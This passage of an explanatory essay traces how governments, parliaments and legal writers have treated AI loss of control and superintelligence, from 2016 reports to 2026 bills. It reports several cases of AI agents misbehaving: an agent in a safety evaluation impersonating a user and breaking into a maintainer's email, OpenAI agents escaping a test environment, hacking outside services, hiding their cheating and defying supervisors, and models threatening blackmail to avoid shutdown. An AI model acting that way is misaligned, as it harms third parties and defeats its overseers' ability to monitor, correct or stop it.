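Christiano could also point to things real systems had done. Earlier in 2026, during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. The software's maintainer stood in its way, so the agent created a false user to argue that the code was reasonable and broke into the maintainer's email. One incident in a test is little evidence of how often such things happen, but the agent treated a person as an obstacle to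 a goal that had nothing to do with people, as Omohundro had predicted in 2008.

Christiano gave several probabilities that month, and they refer to different events:

- About 10%, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", for an AI takeover within a year, as he told a podcast quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
- "Maybe 20 percent" that within a year, misaligned AI stops people from going about their lives normally. This includes collateral damage as well as death or enslavement.
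- "Something like a coin flip" for a takeover if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can.

Wilkins (2026) opened *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* by saying that a coin toss might be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano had given those odds for the most reckless course of development, not for the coming year. The mistake resembles that of the 2015 Sophos headline, except that here the original figures were already alarming.

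Wilkins also asked why someone who believes this would sit on OpenAI's board. Christiano might answer that he can do more about the danger from the inside. The question bears on his consistency, not on the size of the risk. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano wants developers to slow down at once, which he described as "not training GPT-7", until they are able to stop later if they must. He stressed that he spoke as a private citizen, and Constantin reports that he admitted few others share his view that laboratories should stop improving their training algorithms now.

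## How governments and parliaments took up the question

Governments do not have to answer open letters. By 2016 some officials had begun to write about superintelligence anyway, but a mention in an official document can mean very different things. There are four possible responses:

- Officials can ignore the idea and write about AI as if machines will never outthink people or escape their control.
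- They can mention it in order to set it aside, usually with a reason why it should not affect policy.
- They can fund research on it or ask others to study it.
- They can treat it as a ground for action, meaning a reason to restrict what developers may build.

### Washington and London, 2016 to 2018

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a committee of officials from across the US government. The committee described Good's intelligence explosion and the fear that people might be unable to control the result. It concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

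The committee agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. It also thought that the government's best near-term policies were almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. It said officials should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on the longer term.

The argument that the policies overlap works only while superintelligence is far off. Some measures, such as a limit on how capable AI systems may be, make sense only if superintelligence is a real prospect. A government that expects it within five years cannot leave those measures for later, as it could if it expected to have decades.

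In the same month, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The committee thought it too soon for rules covering the whole field, but wanted careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once. It recommended a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Because the committee called for study of AI in general, the report is only weak evidence that members of parliament took superintelligence seriously.

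In its 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a House of Lords committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real risks of AI were more mundane, though still pressing. By January 2026, however, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the committee, was backing an international call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

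### How the European Parliament cut a warning

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, presented a draft resolution on robots to the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. Much of it dealt with who should pay when a robot causes damage. But one recital (a "whereas" clause giving a reason for the resolution) in the *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) went much further than the White House did that year. Delvaux wrote that AI could surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its capacity "to ensure the survival of the species".

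Her proposals did not match the warning. In the draft's paragraph on research, she called for programmes with "short-term verification" of their results, which would reveal little about a danger decades away.

That October, committee members proposed five amendments to the recital. The European Parliament published them alongside the original text. The table compares them with the version the committee approved in January 2017.

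| Version | When AI might surpass people | Clause on control and survival |
|---|---|---|
| Delvaux's draft | Within a few decades | Included |
| Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg | Deleted | Deleted |
| Axel Voss | Within a few decades | Deleted |
| Angel Dzhambazki | Within a few decades | Kept, but the challenge would come "at some future point" if nobody monitored AI closely |
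| Notis Marias | Within a few decades, but only "to some degree" | Kept |
| Delvaux's own amendment | "In a long-term perspective" | Kept |
| Committee's final version | "In the long-term" | Deleted |

The final version matches none of the five. It combines Voss's cut with Delvaux's later date, so it was probably a compromise. Delvaux had given up the earlier date herself but had tried to keep the warning about control and survival.

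The members gave no written reasons for these amendments. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) also omits the draft's promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term and its mention of robots that might become self-aware. The committee cut optimistic predictions about the distant future as well as warnings, which suggests that its members disliked speculation in a legal text more than they doubted this particular danger.

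According to Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)*, Kallas, who later became prime minister of Estonia, wanted to delete the opening recital about Frankenstein's monster. The committee kept that recital but left out a new one, proposed by Marias, that cited the objections of "Steven Hawking".

The committee also added two passages to the resolution, which no longer contained the warning about control. One called for research into the "possible long-term risks and opportunities" of AI, and the other described it as essential to guarantee that humans "have control over intelligent machines at all times".

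It is not clear which member proposed that demand. The clause just before it, saying that robots should complement human abilities and not replace them, came word for word from the industry committee, whose rapporteur was Kallas. Two other committees had asked for something similar to that demand. The employment committee wanted design processes "ensuring human control". The civil liberties committee wanted robots and AI to obey people and remain under their control, especially systems that might learn by themselves or even "self-modify". That last phrase is fairly close to the worry about self-improving machines.

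Taken literally, control "at all times" would rule out even a self-driving car that ignores a toddler's wish to switch it off. In an annex, the committee asked designers to build in "kill switches", but only where these were "consistent with reasonable design objectives", which seems to leave much of the decision to the designer.

The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017). Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, lists separate recorded votes on all or part of nine recitals, which indicate what members were arguing about. Eight of these recitals concerned jobs, wealth or how the law should treat robots. The recital about AI surpassing human intellect was not among the nine, presumably because it no longer committed anyone to anything.

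The later controversy was also about a different issue, the Parliament's suggestion to study whether the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons", legally responsible for the damage they cause. Agence Europe's *Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* reports that 162 experts wrote an open letter criticising the idea as "deformed by science fiction". Delvaux answered that they had read only part of her report.

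The Parliament's text asked for study of the long-term risks. The members had removed the sentence that connected the demand for human control to superintelligence, so that demand is a weaker ground for action than it looks. They also asked the European Commission to propose legislation only on technology foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, and had just described machines cleverer than people as a long-term possibility.

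The demand for human control continued after the resolution. The *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework*, a 2020 text on AI ethics published by Statewatch, softened it by calling for people to be able to retrieve control "at any time", which would allow a machine to run unsupervised in between. A later text on military and civil AI, listed by Parltrack, called for a human always to have the means "to correct, halt or disable" a system. People would lose almost exactly these abilities if they lost control of an AI system.

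### Bletchley and the study of loss of control

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In the main passage on control, which the House of Lords Library quotes, the signatories expected substantial risks from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They called it "especially urgent" to understand these risks better and work out how to address them.

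The passage does not mention superintelligence or extinction. In it, the governments committed to learning more and considering what to do, so the declaration belongs with the calls for study. Still, seven years after the White House committee wanted long-term concerns to have little influence on policy, governments were holding a summit partly about control.

The British government put money and staff behind the commitment. At the summit it launched the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. One of the institute's teams designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, for example by having people check behaviour that an AI monitor has flagged as suspicious. Another team funds alignment research. The government also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for a loss-of-control emergency. In its July 2025 report,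 RAND advised governments to agree on a definition of loss of control, which they still lacked, and on criteria for detecting it.

The declaration from the Seoul summit in 2024 reaffirmed the commitments to safety, but the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 dealt mainly with inclusivity and sustainability. Britain did not sign the Paris statement. Clement-Jones later listed this refusal among the discouraging signs on superintelligence, but it is weak evidence of the government's view on that subject, since the statement was mostly about others.

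Governments that attended the Bletchley summit also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio. As the House of Lords Library summarises it, the January 2025 edition describes two ways in which people could lose control:

- **Passive loss of control** occurs when people stop supervising AI properly. Its decisions may be too fast or complex to follow, people may trust them too much, or competition may push companies to automate more than they can oversee.
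- **Active loss of control** occurs when a system undermines human control. Someone may have designed it to do so, or its goals may differ from what its developers intended, in which case it might deceive them or hide its abilities during tests.

Loss of control, which can be passive or active, is a much wider subject than the one Bostrom wrote about. If a bank's staff approve every loan a program recommends because nobody can follow its reasoning, the bank has passively lost some control, even though the program may not be very intelligent. Active loss through misalignment is close to the control problem in Bostrom's sense. An official who takes "loss of control" seriously may have either kind in mind.

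Bengio and his colleagues found that some systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of the abilities needed to undermine oversight. At the end of 2025, the library's briefing still reported that experts agreed existing systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. The AI Security Institute had reported that December that some of the necessary abilities were improving.

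The security services had also taken up the subject. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, included AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control" among potential future risks. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm it could cause. He thus avoided the mistake, made by many reviewers of Bostrom's book, of assuming that the danger depends on malice. Like earlier responses, his was to study the danger, and he proposed starting now.

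Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won that year's election, but by January 2026 its government had not published a bill to do this. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told a Commons committee that she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act, not "a big all-encompassing bill".

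### The Lords debate of 8 January 2026

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, took McCallum's warning as the occasion for a short debate. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of the British Parliament, he asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He feared that only about five years remained to do this.

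Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and more than 100 British parliamentarians support it. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour member, also credited its briefings for her understanding that "no technical solution is in sight". The debate therefore partly shows what a well-organised campaign can achieve, and is weaker evidence of independent concern than the number of speakers, twelve, might suggest.

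Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, supported a prohibition until people know how to control superintelligence. Baroness Cass agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said, except that she thought his estimate of five years might be too long. Several other speakers did not follow the campaign's line and wanted regulation without calling for a ban.

Baroness Kidron used the word "control" differently. She feared that Britain would come to depend on American technology that it could neither inspect nor stop using, and cited a new £240 million defence contract with the data company Palantir. She argued that AI would evade control because people had designed systems in which "no one is responsible", not because it suddenly became clever. This is close to passive loss of control, though here the British state could lose control while an American company kept it.

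Baroness Bennett, a Green, first set superintelligence aside, saying there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI and citing experts who think language models will never reach it without something like a physical body. She then raised a risk that does not depend on how intelligent the AI is. She pointed to a power cut in Berlin that had left 45,000 households without electricity, and asked what would happen to flood warnings and other services that relied on AI if the power or data failed.

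Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that it was acting "decisively" to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. His evidence was mostly research. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, and its alignment project would distribute up to £15 million, which is only part of what the government spends on safety. He also said that around £500 million backed a new unit to support British AI companies.

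Leong endorsed none of Fairfax's three requests. He argued that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, for example when a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave developers of general AI a "free pass". Leong answered that AI has many layers and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

Clement-Jones had the stronger argument on superintelligence. Rules on use can protect a loan applicant, but they come too late if a system becomes dangerous while its developers are still training or testing it. Leong himself told the House that some experts expected AGI by 2030, which is within the 10 to 15 years covered by the European Parliament's 2017 request for legislation.

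### The call for a moratorium

Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. He too thanked ControlAI for its support. The ten members who spoke before the minister were evenly split, according to the Hansard (2026) record for 29 January.

| Speaker | Affiliation | View of a moratorium |
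|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt | Labour | For; countries have agreed treaties in equally turbulent times |
| Lord Strasburger | Liberal Democrat | For; "our only hope", however hard to agree |
| Bishop of Hereford | Church of England | For, until machines have virtues such as wisdom and people can shut them down safely |
| Baroness Foster | Non-affiliated | For; Britain could lead the diplomacy |
| Lord Clement-Jones | Liberal Democrat | For; nobody can regulate the use of something cleverer than the regulator |
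| Baroness Neville-Jones | Conservative | Desirable, but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump is US president |
| Lord Tarassenko | Crossbench (no party) | Unenforceable |
| Lord Patel | Crossbench (no party) | Would not work; prefers regulation and cooperation |
| Lord Markham | Conservative | Against a one-sided halt that lets others get there first |
| Lord Stevenson | Labour | Against suppressing superintelligence at all |

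Only Stevenson objected to the aim itself, arguing that inquiry and discovery are "deeply ingrained in the human psyche". The other four doubters mostly accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous but questioned whether a moratorium could work. In 2018 the Lords committee had doubted that the subject deserved much of its time.

Markham gave the most detailed case against. He argued that nuclear weapons had spread to North Korea even though they require huge, visible facilities, and that superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide. He therefore worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than about the West building it.

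Markham's objection is a strong one against a halt by Britain alone, but Hunt had asked for an international halt. Goldsmith had also partly answered the objection on 8 January. The most advanced AI depends on chips made with a small supply of specialised machines, and developers install those chips in enormous data centres, which governments could monitor. A terrorist group could not easily hide such a project. The objection would become stronger if better methods let developers build a superintelligence with much less hardware.

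Supporters of a moratorium cited earlier treaties as precedents. Hunt pointed to a Cold War nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he said over 98% of countries had ratified. Clement-Jones pointed to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and said that every country had signed it within two years, although it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. These agreements covered weapons and chemicals that already existed, so negotiators could describe exactly what they were restricting, whereas a treaty on superintelligence would have to define something that nobody has built.

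The Warnock committee, which considered the ethics of human embryo research in the early 1980s, is a precedent that deals with that difficulty better. Baroness Harding had suggested on 8 January that Britain follow its example. The committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on embryos beyond 14 days, when they could keep embryos alive for only about two days. Hunt took up the comparison because it shows a country setting a limit before anyone could reach it. But an embryo's age in days is easy to count, while there is no agreed measure of how close a machine is to superintelligence. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, had made a related point, also on 8 January, when he called for an internationally accepted definition of AGI.

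Tarassenko offered a scale from Google DeepMind on which AI rises from level 1, comparable to an unskilled person, to level 5, which outperforms everyone. He placed general AI at level 1 and expected the next generation of models to move beyond it. Google DeepMind's researchers had given general AI that rating in 2023, so it was already out of date when he used it.

The speeches show that the technical arguments had reached parliament. Strasburger described an intelligence explosion and instrumental convergence, though he did not use the latter term. Clement-Jones used the phrase "control problem" and credited it to Stuart Russell.

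Speakers also repeated some mistakes. Strasburger defined misaligned systems as ones whose goals "have been changed", although the usual worry is that training never gives them the right goals. He also said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In AI Impacts' survey of that year, just under half did. The Bishop of Hereford described "super AI" that had threatened to blackmail its programmers to avoid being switched off. That behaviour came from experiments in which researchers placed ordinary models in invented situations to see what they would do.

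Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the government without mentioning a moratorium. She described the work of the AI Security Institute, including its research on systems that might evade human control, and Britain's part in international discussions. She said she was "unable to speculate" on further legislation before any announcement to Parliament. She neither accepted nor explicitly rejected Hunt's proposal, but nothing in her reply suggested that the government planned to pursue it.

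She came closest to giving a reason at the end, when she said that Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI would "keep us safest of all". She argued that a country is more secure if it is competitive and has influence over those who build the technology. This is a reasonable answer to Kidron's worry about depending on foreign companies, but a poor one to Hunt's fear that nobody, including the country that built it, could control a superintelligence.

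## Loss of control and superintelligence in legal writing and legislation

Members of the House of Lords did not have to settle who would pay, or who could give orders, if control over superintelligence failed in order to call for that control. Legal writers had begun working on those questions about two decades earlier. They took most of their account of the danger from the writers already described, and had to put it in terms that a court or an agency could apply.

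### Posner and McGinnis

Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, applied cost–benefit analysis in *Catastrophe* (2004) to disasters that people tend to ignore because they are so unlikely, such as an asteroid strike or a particle accelerator accident. AI was a small part of the book. Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) quotes Posner's warning that military robots might "prove indiscriminately destructive and turn on their creators" unless people programmed them carefully. Under Posner's method, a small chance of this could justify spending money now if the loss would be large enough. But the method requires an estimate of the probability, and nobody had a good one for AI.

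John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, devoted an essay to the subject, *Accelerating AI* (2010). He opposed a ban on research, mainly because governments could not enforce it. Nuclear plants are large and easy to see, but McGinnis thought institutions "no richer than colleges" could do AI research. He wanted the government to fund work on Friendly AI instead, much as the National Institutes of Health fund medical research.

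McGinnis's premise about cost has aged badly, because only a few companies can afford the data centres that the leading models of 2026 need.

### Scherer's two kinds of loss of control

In 2016, Matthew Scherer, a practising attorney, published the fullest early treatment of AI control in a law journal. At the time, very few laws dealt specifically with AI, and almost no court had set a standard for who should be liable when an AI system caused harm.

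Scherer divided loss of control into two kinds. Those legally responsible for operating and supervising a system lose *local* control when they can no longer control it, while *general* control is lost when nobody can. If a thief takes over a delivery drone by radio, its owner loses local control, but general control remains because the thief can still land the drone. If the drone's software locks everyone out, general control is lost too.

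Scherer listed several ways to lose control, including a corrupted file, a security breach, and a machine that acts faster than people can respond. He was most interested in flawed programming, because the loss of control could then result from a deliberate design choice. Designers often want a system to find answers that people would miss. His example is C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer samples and found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's outcome better than the cancer cells did. Pathologists had not expected this result, and a system that can produce useful surprises can also behave in harmful ways its designers did not expect.

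Scherer added that losing general control need not be a disaster if the system's objectives match the public's. He thought such a match would be hard to achieve, and gave an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook in which a machine instructed to minimise human suffering might end the human race as the surest way to do so, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise.

Much of this came from the network that had promoted the idea from the start. Scherer's discussion of the difficulty of defining human values cites an essay by Muehlhauser and Bostrom, another by Russell, and MIRI's research agenda. He takes his definition of superintelligence from Bostrom, and other footnotes cite Posner, McGinnis, Omohundro and Vinge. He also thanks Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, for comments on drafts. The article shows that the control problem had reached a leading law journal, but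 it relies too much on this network to be independent support for the claim that the problem is real.

Scherer wrote that "one need not accept the plausibility of such existential risk scenarios" to see that control will become a problem as machines grow more capable. Trading programs already bought and sold shares in billionths of a second, too fast for anyone to step in.

Scherer borrowed the assumption that an AI's objectives are determined by its initial programming, but today's models acquire theirs through training. This makes the legal problem he described harder, because a court would have to decide whether a developer should have foreseen the effects of a goal that the developer never wrote.

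### Why suing afterwards may not work

Tort law lets people who are harmed sue whoever is legally responsible. Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them gives other people a reason to be careful. Scherer saw two difficulties in relying on tort law for AI.

The first problem is causation. A learning system's behavior depends partly on what it encounters after its release, and a court might treat that experience as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that relieves the maker of liability. Victims could then have nobody to sue. Having many contributors makes the problem harder. On one day in April 2015, nine people in at least four countries changed the code of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that anyone could build into a product.

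Scherer's second difficulty is control. After a loss of local control, somebody can usually still stop the system, and the victims can sue, which gives the next operator a reason to take more care. After a loss of general control, nobody can carry out a court's order to shut the system down. Scherer concluded that if systems beyond general control are more than a theoretical possibility, people must act before the harm occurs.

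Liability is also a weak deterrent when the possible harm is larger than the company. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $200 million would remove the danger. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of $1 billion. But a company worth $5 billion can pay at most $5 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. If the harm is human extinction, the company would never pay anything, because there would be no courts to enforce liability.

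### Certification

Scherer proposed that a new agency should certify AI systems as safe. Makers and operators of certified systems would face limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The legislature would set the aims, the agency would supply the expertise, and the courts would decide who had to pay after an accident.

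This gives companies a good reason to seek certification for a delivery robot or a medical program, but the scheme does not forbid uncertified systems. A developer who accepted strict liability could lawfully run one, and the $5 billion company in the example would still expect to lose only $50 million. By Scherer's own reasoning, certification with differential liability addresses local loss of control much better than general loss of control. To address general loss of control, the agency would need the power to refuse permission.

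He was right that large companies would probably lead AI development, which makes it easier to regulate, and he cited Google's purchase of DeepMind for $500 million as an early sign. He was less accurate about who would regulate them. He thought one state's rules were unlikely to have much effect because research can move so easily, yet California later passed one of the first laws on frontier models.

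### The flash crash as a test

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is Scherer's main example of the trouble that fast, autonomous systems can already cause. As trading programs reacted to one another's sales, the Dow Jones index fell hundreds of points within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

It fits badly into his two categories, loss of local control and loss of general control. Each program was probably doing roughly what its owners had told it to do, and each firm could switch its own program off, as several did. If so, few firms had lost even local control. Yet for several minutes nobody was directing the market as a whole. General control was never lost either, because the exchange that handled the main futures contract had an automatic safeguard that paused trading for five seconds, which was enough to steady prices.

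The distinction assumes a single system with an identifiable person in charge, but the crash came from many systems interacting. A lawyer who asked only whether each firm controlled its own program would have found little wrong. This limitation matters more now that one company may run thousands of AI agents at once.

The aftermath of the crash supports Scherer's doubts about acting late. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but deaths could not be undone this way. US prosecutors did not charge a trader with contributing to the crash until 2015.

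### Calo's doubts and the case for regulating AI itself

Some legal scholars thought the larger danger was too remote to guide the law. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* (2017), argued that AI posed no existential threat in the foreseeable future. Many AI researchers then shared this view, and it was a reasonable basis for deciding what a legislature should do first. But it does not refute Scherer's narrower point about control, which applies to a trading program as well as to a superintelligence. It also depends on a forecast, and most 2017 forecasts of AI progress have been too slow.

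Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin took the opposite side in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Many proposals would regulate particular uses of AI, with separate rules for hiring and medicine, for example. Arbel, Tokson and Lin argued that the law should also regulate AI systems themselves, as a precaution. Lord Clement-Jones later made the same argument against Lord Leong in the House of Lords. The drawback of this approach is that regulators must judge a general system without knowing how people will use it, so they may restrict many harmless uses as well.

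### What the laws in force cover

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates both uses of AI and general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and the Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Recital 110's examples of such risks include unintended issues of control, wording repeated from the Bletchley declaration, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The European Parliament had cut a warning about control from its 2017 resolution on robots, and the subject returned in the Act in less dramatic terms.

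A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty, and the Act's binding definition of systemic risk does not mention control. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 defines loss of control more precisely, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers can comply with the Act in other ways, but the code gives regulators a definition they can use.

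California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, goes further because it includes loss of control in a binding definition. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model evades the control of its developer or user, gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

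In Scherer's terms, SB 53 covers a loss of local control. A model that escaped its developer's control could fall under the law even if someone else could stop it, as long as the risk of harm was large enough. The law does not require proof that the model was superintelligent, and it does not ban models for being too capable. It mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state.

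Neither law mentions superintelligence. Of the two ideas, loss of control has entered enacted law, while legal definitions of superintelligence appear in bills.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that two models were involved, while Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* later described more than a thousand agents. Both numbers can be right, because a company can run many agents on one model.

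According to Axios, the agents were looking for answers to an assignment from a safety exercise. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, adds that they sent one another tens of thousands of messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI later acknowledged the system had also reached four other services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems from outside test environments, and Meta disclosed one after a faulty test set-up gave a model internet access.

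The agents got out to reach the answers, which is the kind of behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they wanted freedom for its own sake. OpenAI clearly lost local control. It presumably could have shut the agents down at any time, so it had not lost general control, but that ability was useless for nearly two weeks because OpenAI did not know there was anything to stop. Scherer's definitions cover whether people are able to act, but not whether they know they need to.

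The incident is strong evidence that a company can lose control of its own systems even if no one has built a superintelligence. It is hard to say whether California's SB 53 covers it. The law requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and none of the accounts mentions either. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the break-in at Hugging Face increased that risk enough to qualify.

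### The evaluation bill and the kill switch

Two bills in Congress would have the federal government test for loss of control or stop it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. A developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

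The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" broadly, to include a system acting against its instructions, going beyond the scope its operators intended or subverting a shutdown mechanism. These are failures of local control, and some are common. For example, a coding agent acts against its instructions if it deletes a file its user told it to keep. A definition this broad is reasonable for a programme that collects data on incidents, but it would cause problems in a law that punished every incident.

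Under S. 2938, officials would also help Congress determine whether AI could "reach artificial superintelligence", exceed human control or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely, they would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization". The bill would mainly produce evidence and options, and the programme would end after seven years unless renewed. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists cosponsors from Connecticut and Tennessee, and shows no action after the bill went to the Senate commerce committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

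The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government intervene directly. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled it in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to slow or shut down a model, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Politico lists these possible triggers:

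- an AI that tries to conceal its capabilities or evade a shutdown order
- conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a loss-of-control scenario

The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and, generally, models built with at least $100 million worth of computing power. Companies would also have to build the technical means to shut their models down. This requirement may matter more than the power to order a shutdown, because an order would have no effect without those means.

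A legal kill switch is useful after a loss of local control, when someone else can still stop the system, but not after a loss of general control, when by definition nobody can carry out the order. The trigger for concealed capabilities is therefore the most useful for the risk that worried Bostrom, because it could let officials act while shutdown still works. However, it requires someone to notice the concealment, and in July OpenAI did not notice a thousand agents for nearly two weeks.

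### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went furthest with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. MeriTalk gave 3 September as the date of introduction, but the sponsors called the bill "forthcoming" in their release. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill as still unnumbered on 23 September. It is now S. 5493 in the Senate.

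The Sanders bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same figure used in the EU's presumption of systemic risk. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution (a "corporate death penalty").

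Penalties like these make the definition of "superintelligence" very important, and the sponsors changed theirs between the announcement and the published bill. The first version appears in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released with the announcement.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | How much better | In how many fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | The best human minds | Greatly | Practically every field |
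| S. 2938 | Human performance | Equal or better | Most; the system must also work autonomously for long periods and be potentially able to modify itself in ways that escape control |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September | Human performance | Equal or better | A broad range |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 23 September | Human performance | Better | Most |

Each version from Sanders and Casar has a second, separate criterion. In the published bill, a system meets it if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it performs at other tasks. This criterion is closer to what people fear, but nobody could safely test a system for it directly.

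The summary's first test requires only that a machine match people across a broad range of tasks, which is much closer to AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra would probably also have met the summary's definition of superintelligence, though very few people would have called it a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

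The published text is narrower, but it leaves open which people the machine has to beat. An average adult could do very few of 100 professional tasks drawn from law, medicine, programming and translation. A model that did 60 of them passably would beat that adult at most of the list and count as superintelligent, even if it was worse than a professional at every task. If the comparison is with specialists, the same model would not count. Leading models of 2026 arguably qualify when compared with an average adult but not when compared with specialists. American courts are supposed to resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, which would push them towards the comparison with specialists, but a researcher facing 20 years in prison would want to know beforehand which comparison applies.

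Roll Call reports that, in the week Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, President Trump said he would call all AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". This broader use of the term is another reason to define it clearly.

### The ban on precursors

The bill's list of banned traits may matter more than its definition of superintelligence. The Sanders and Casar bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. These traits include a system's ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

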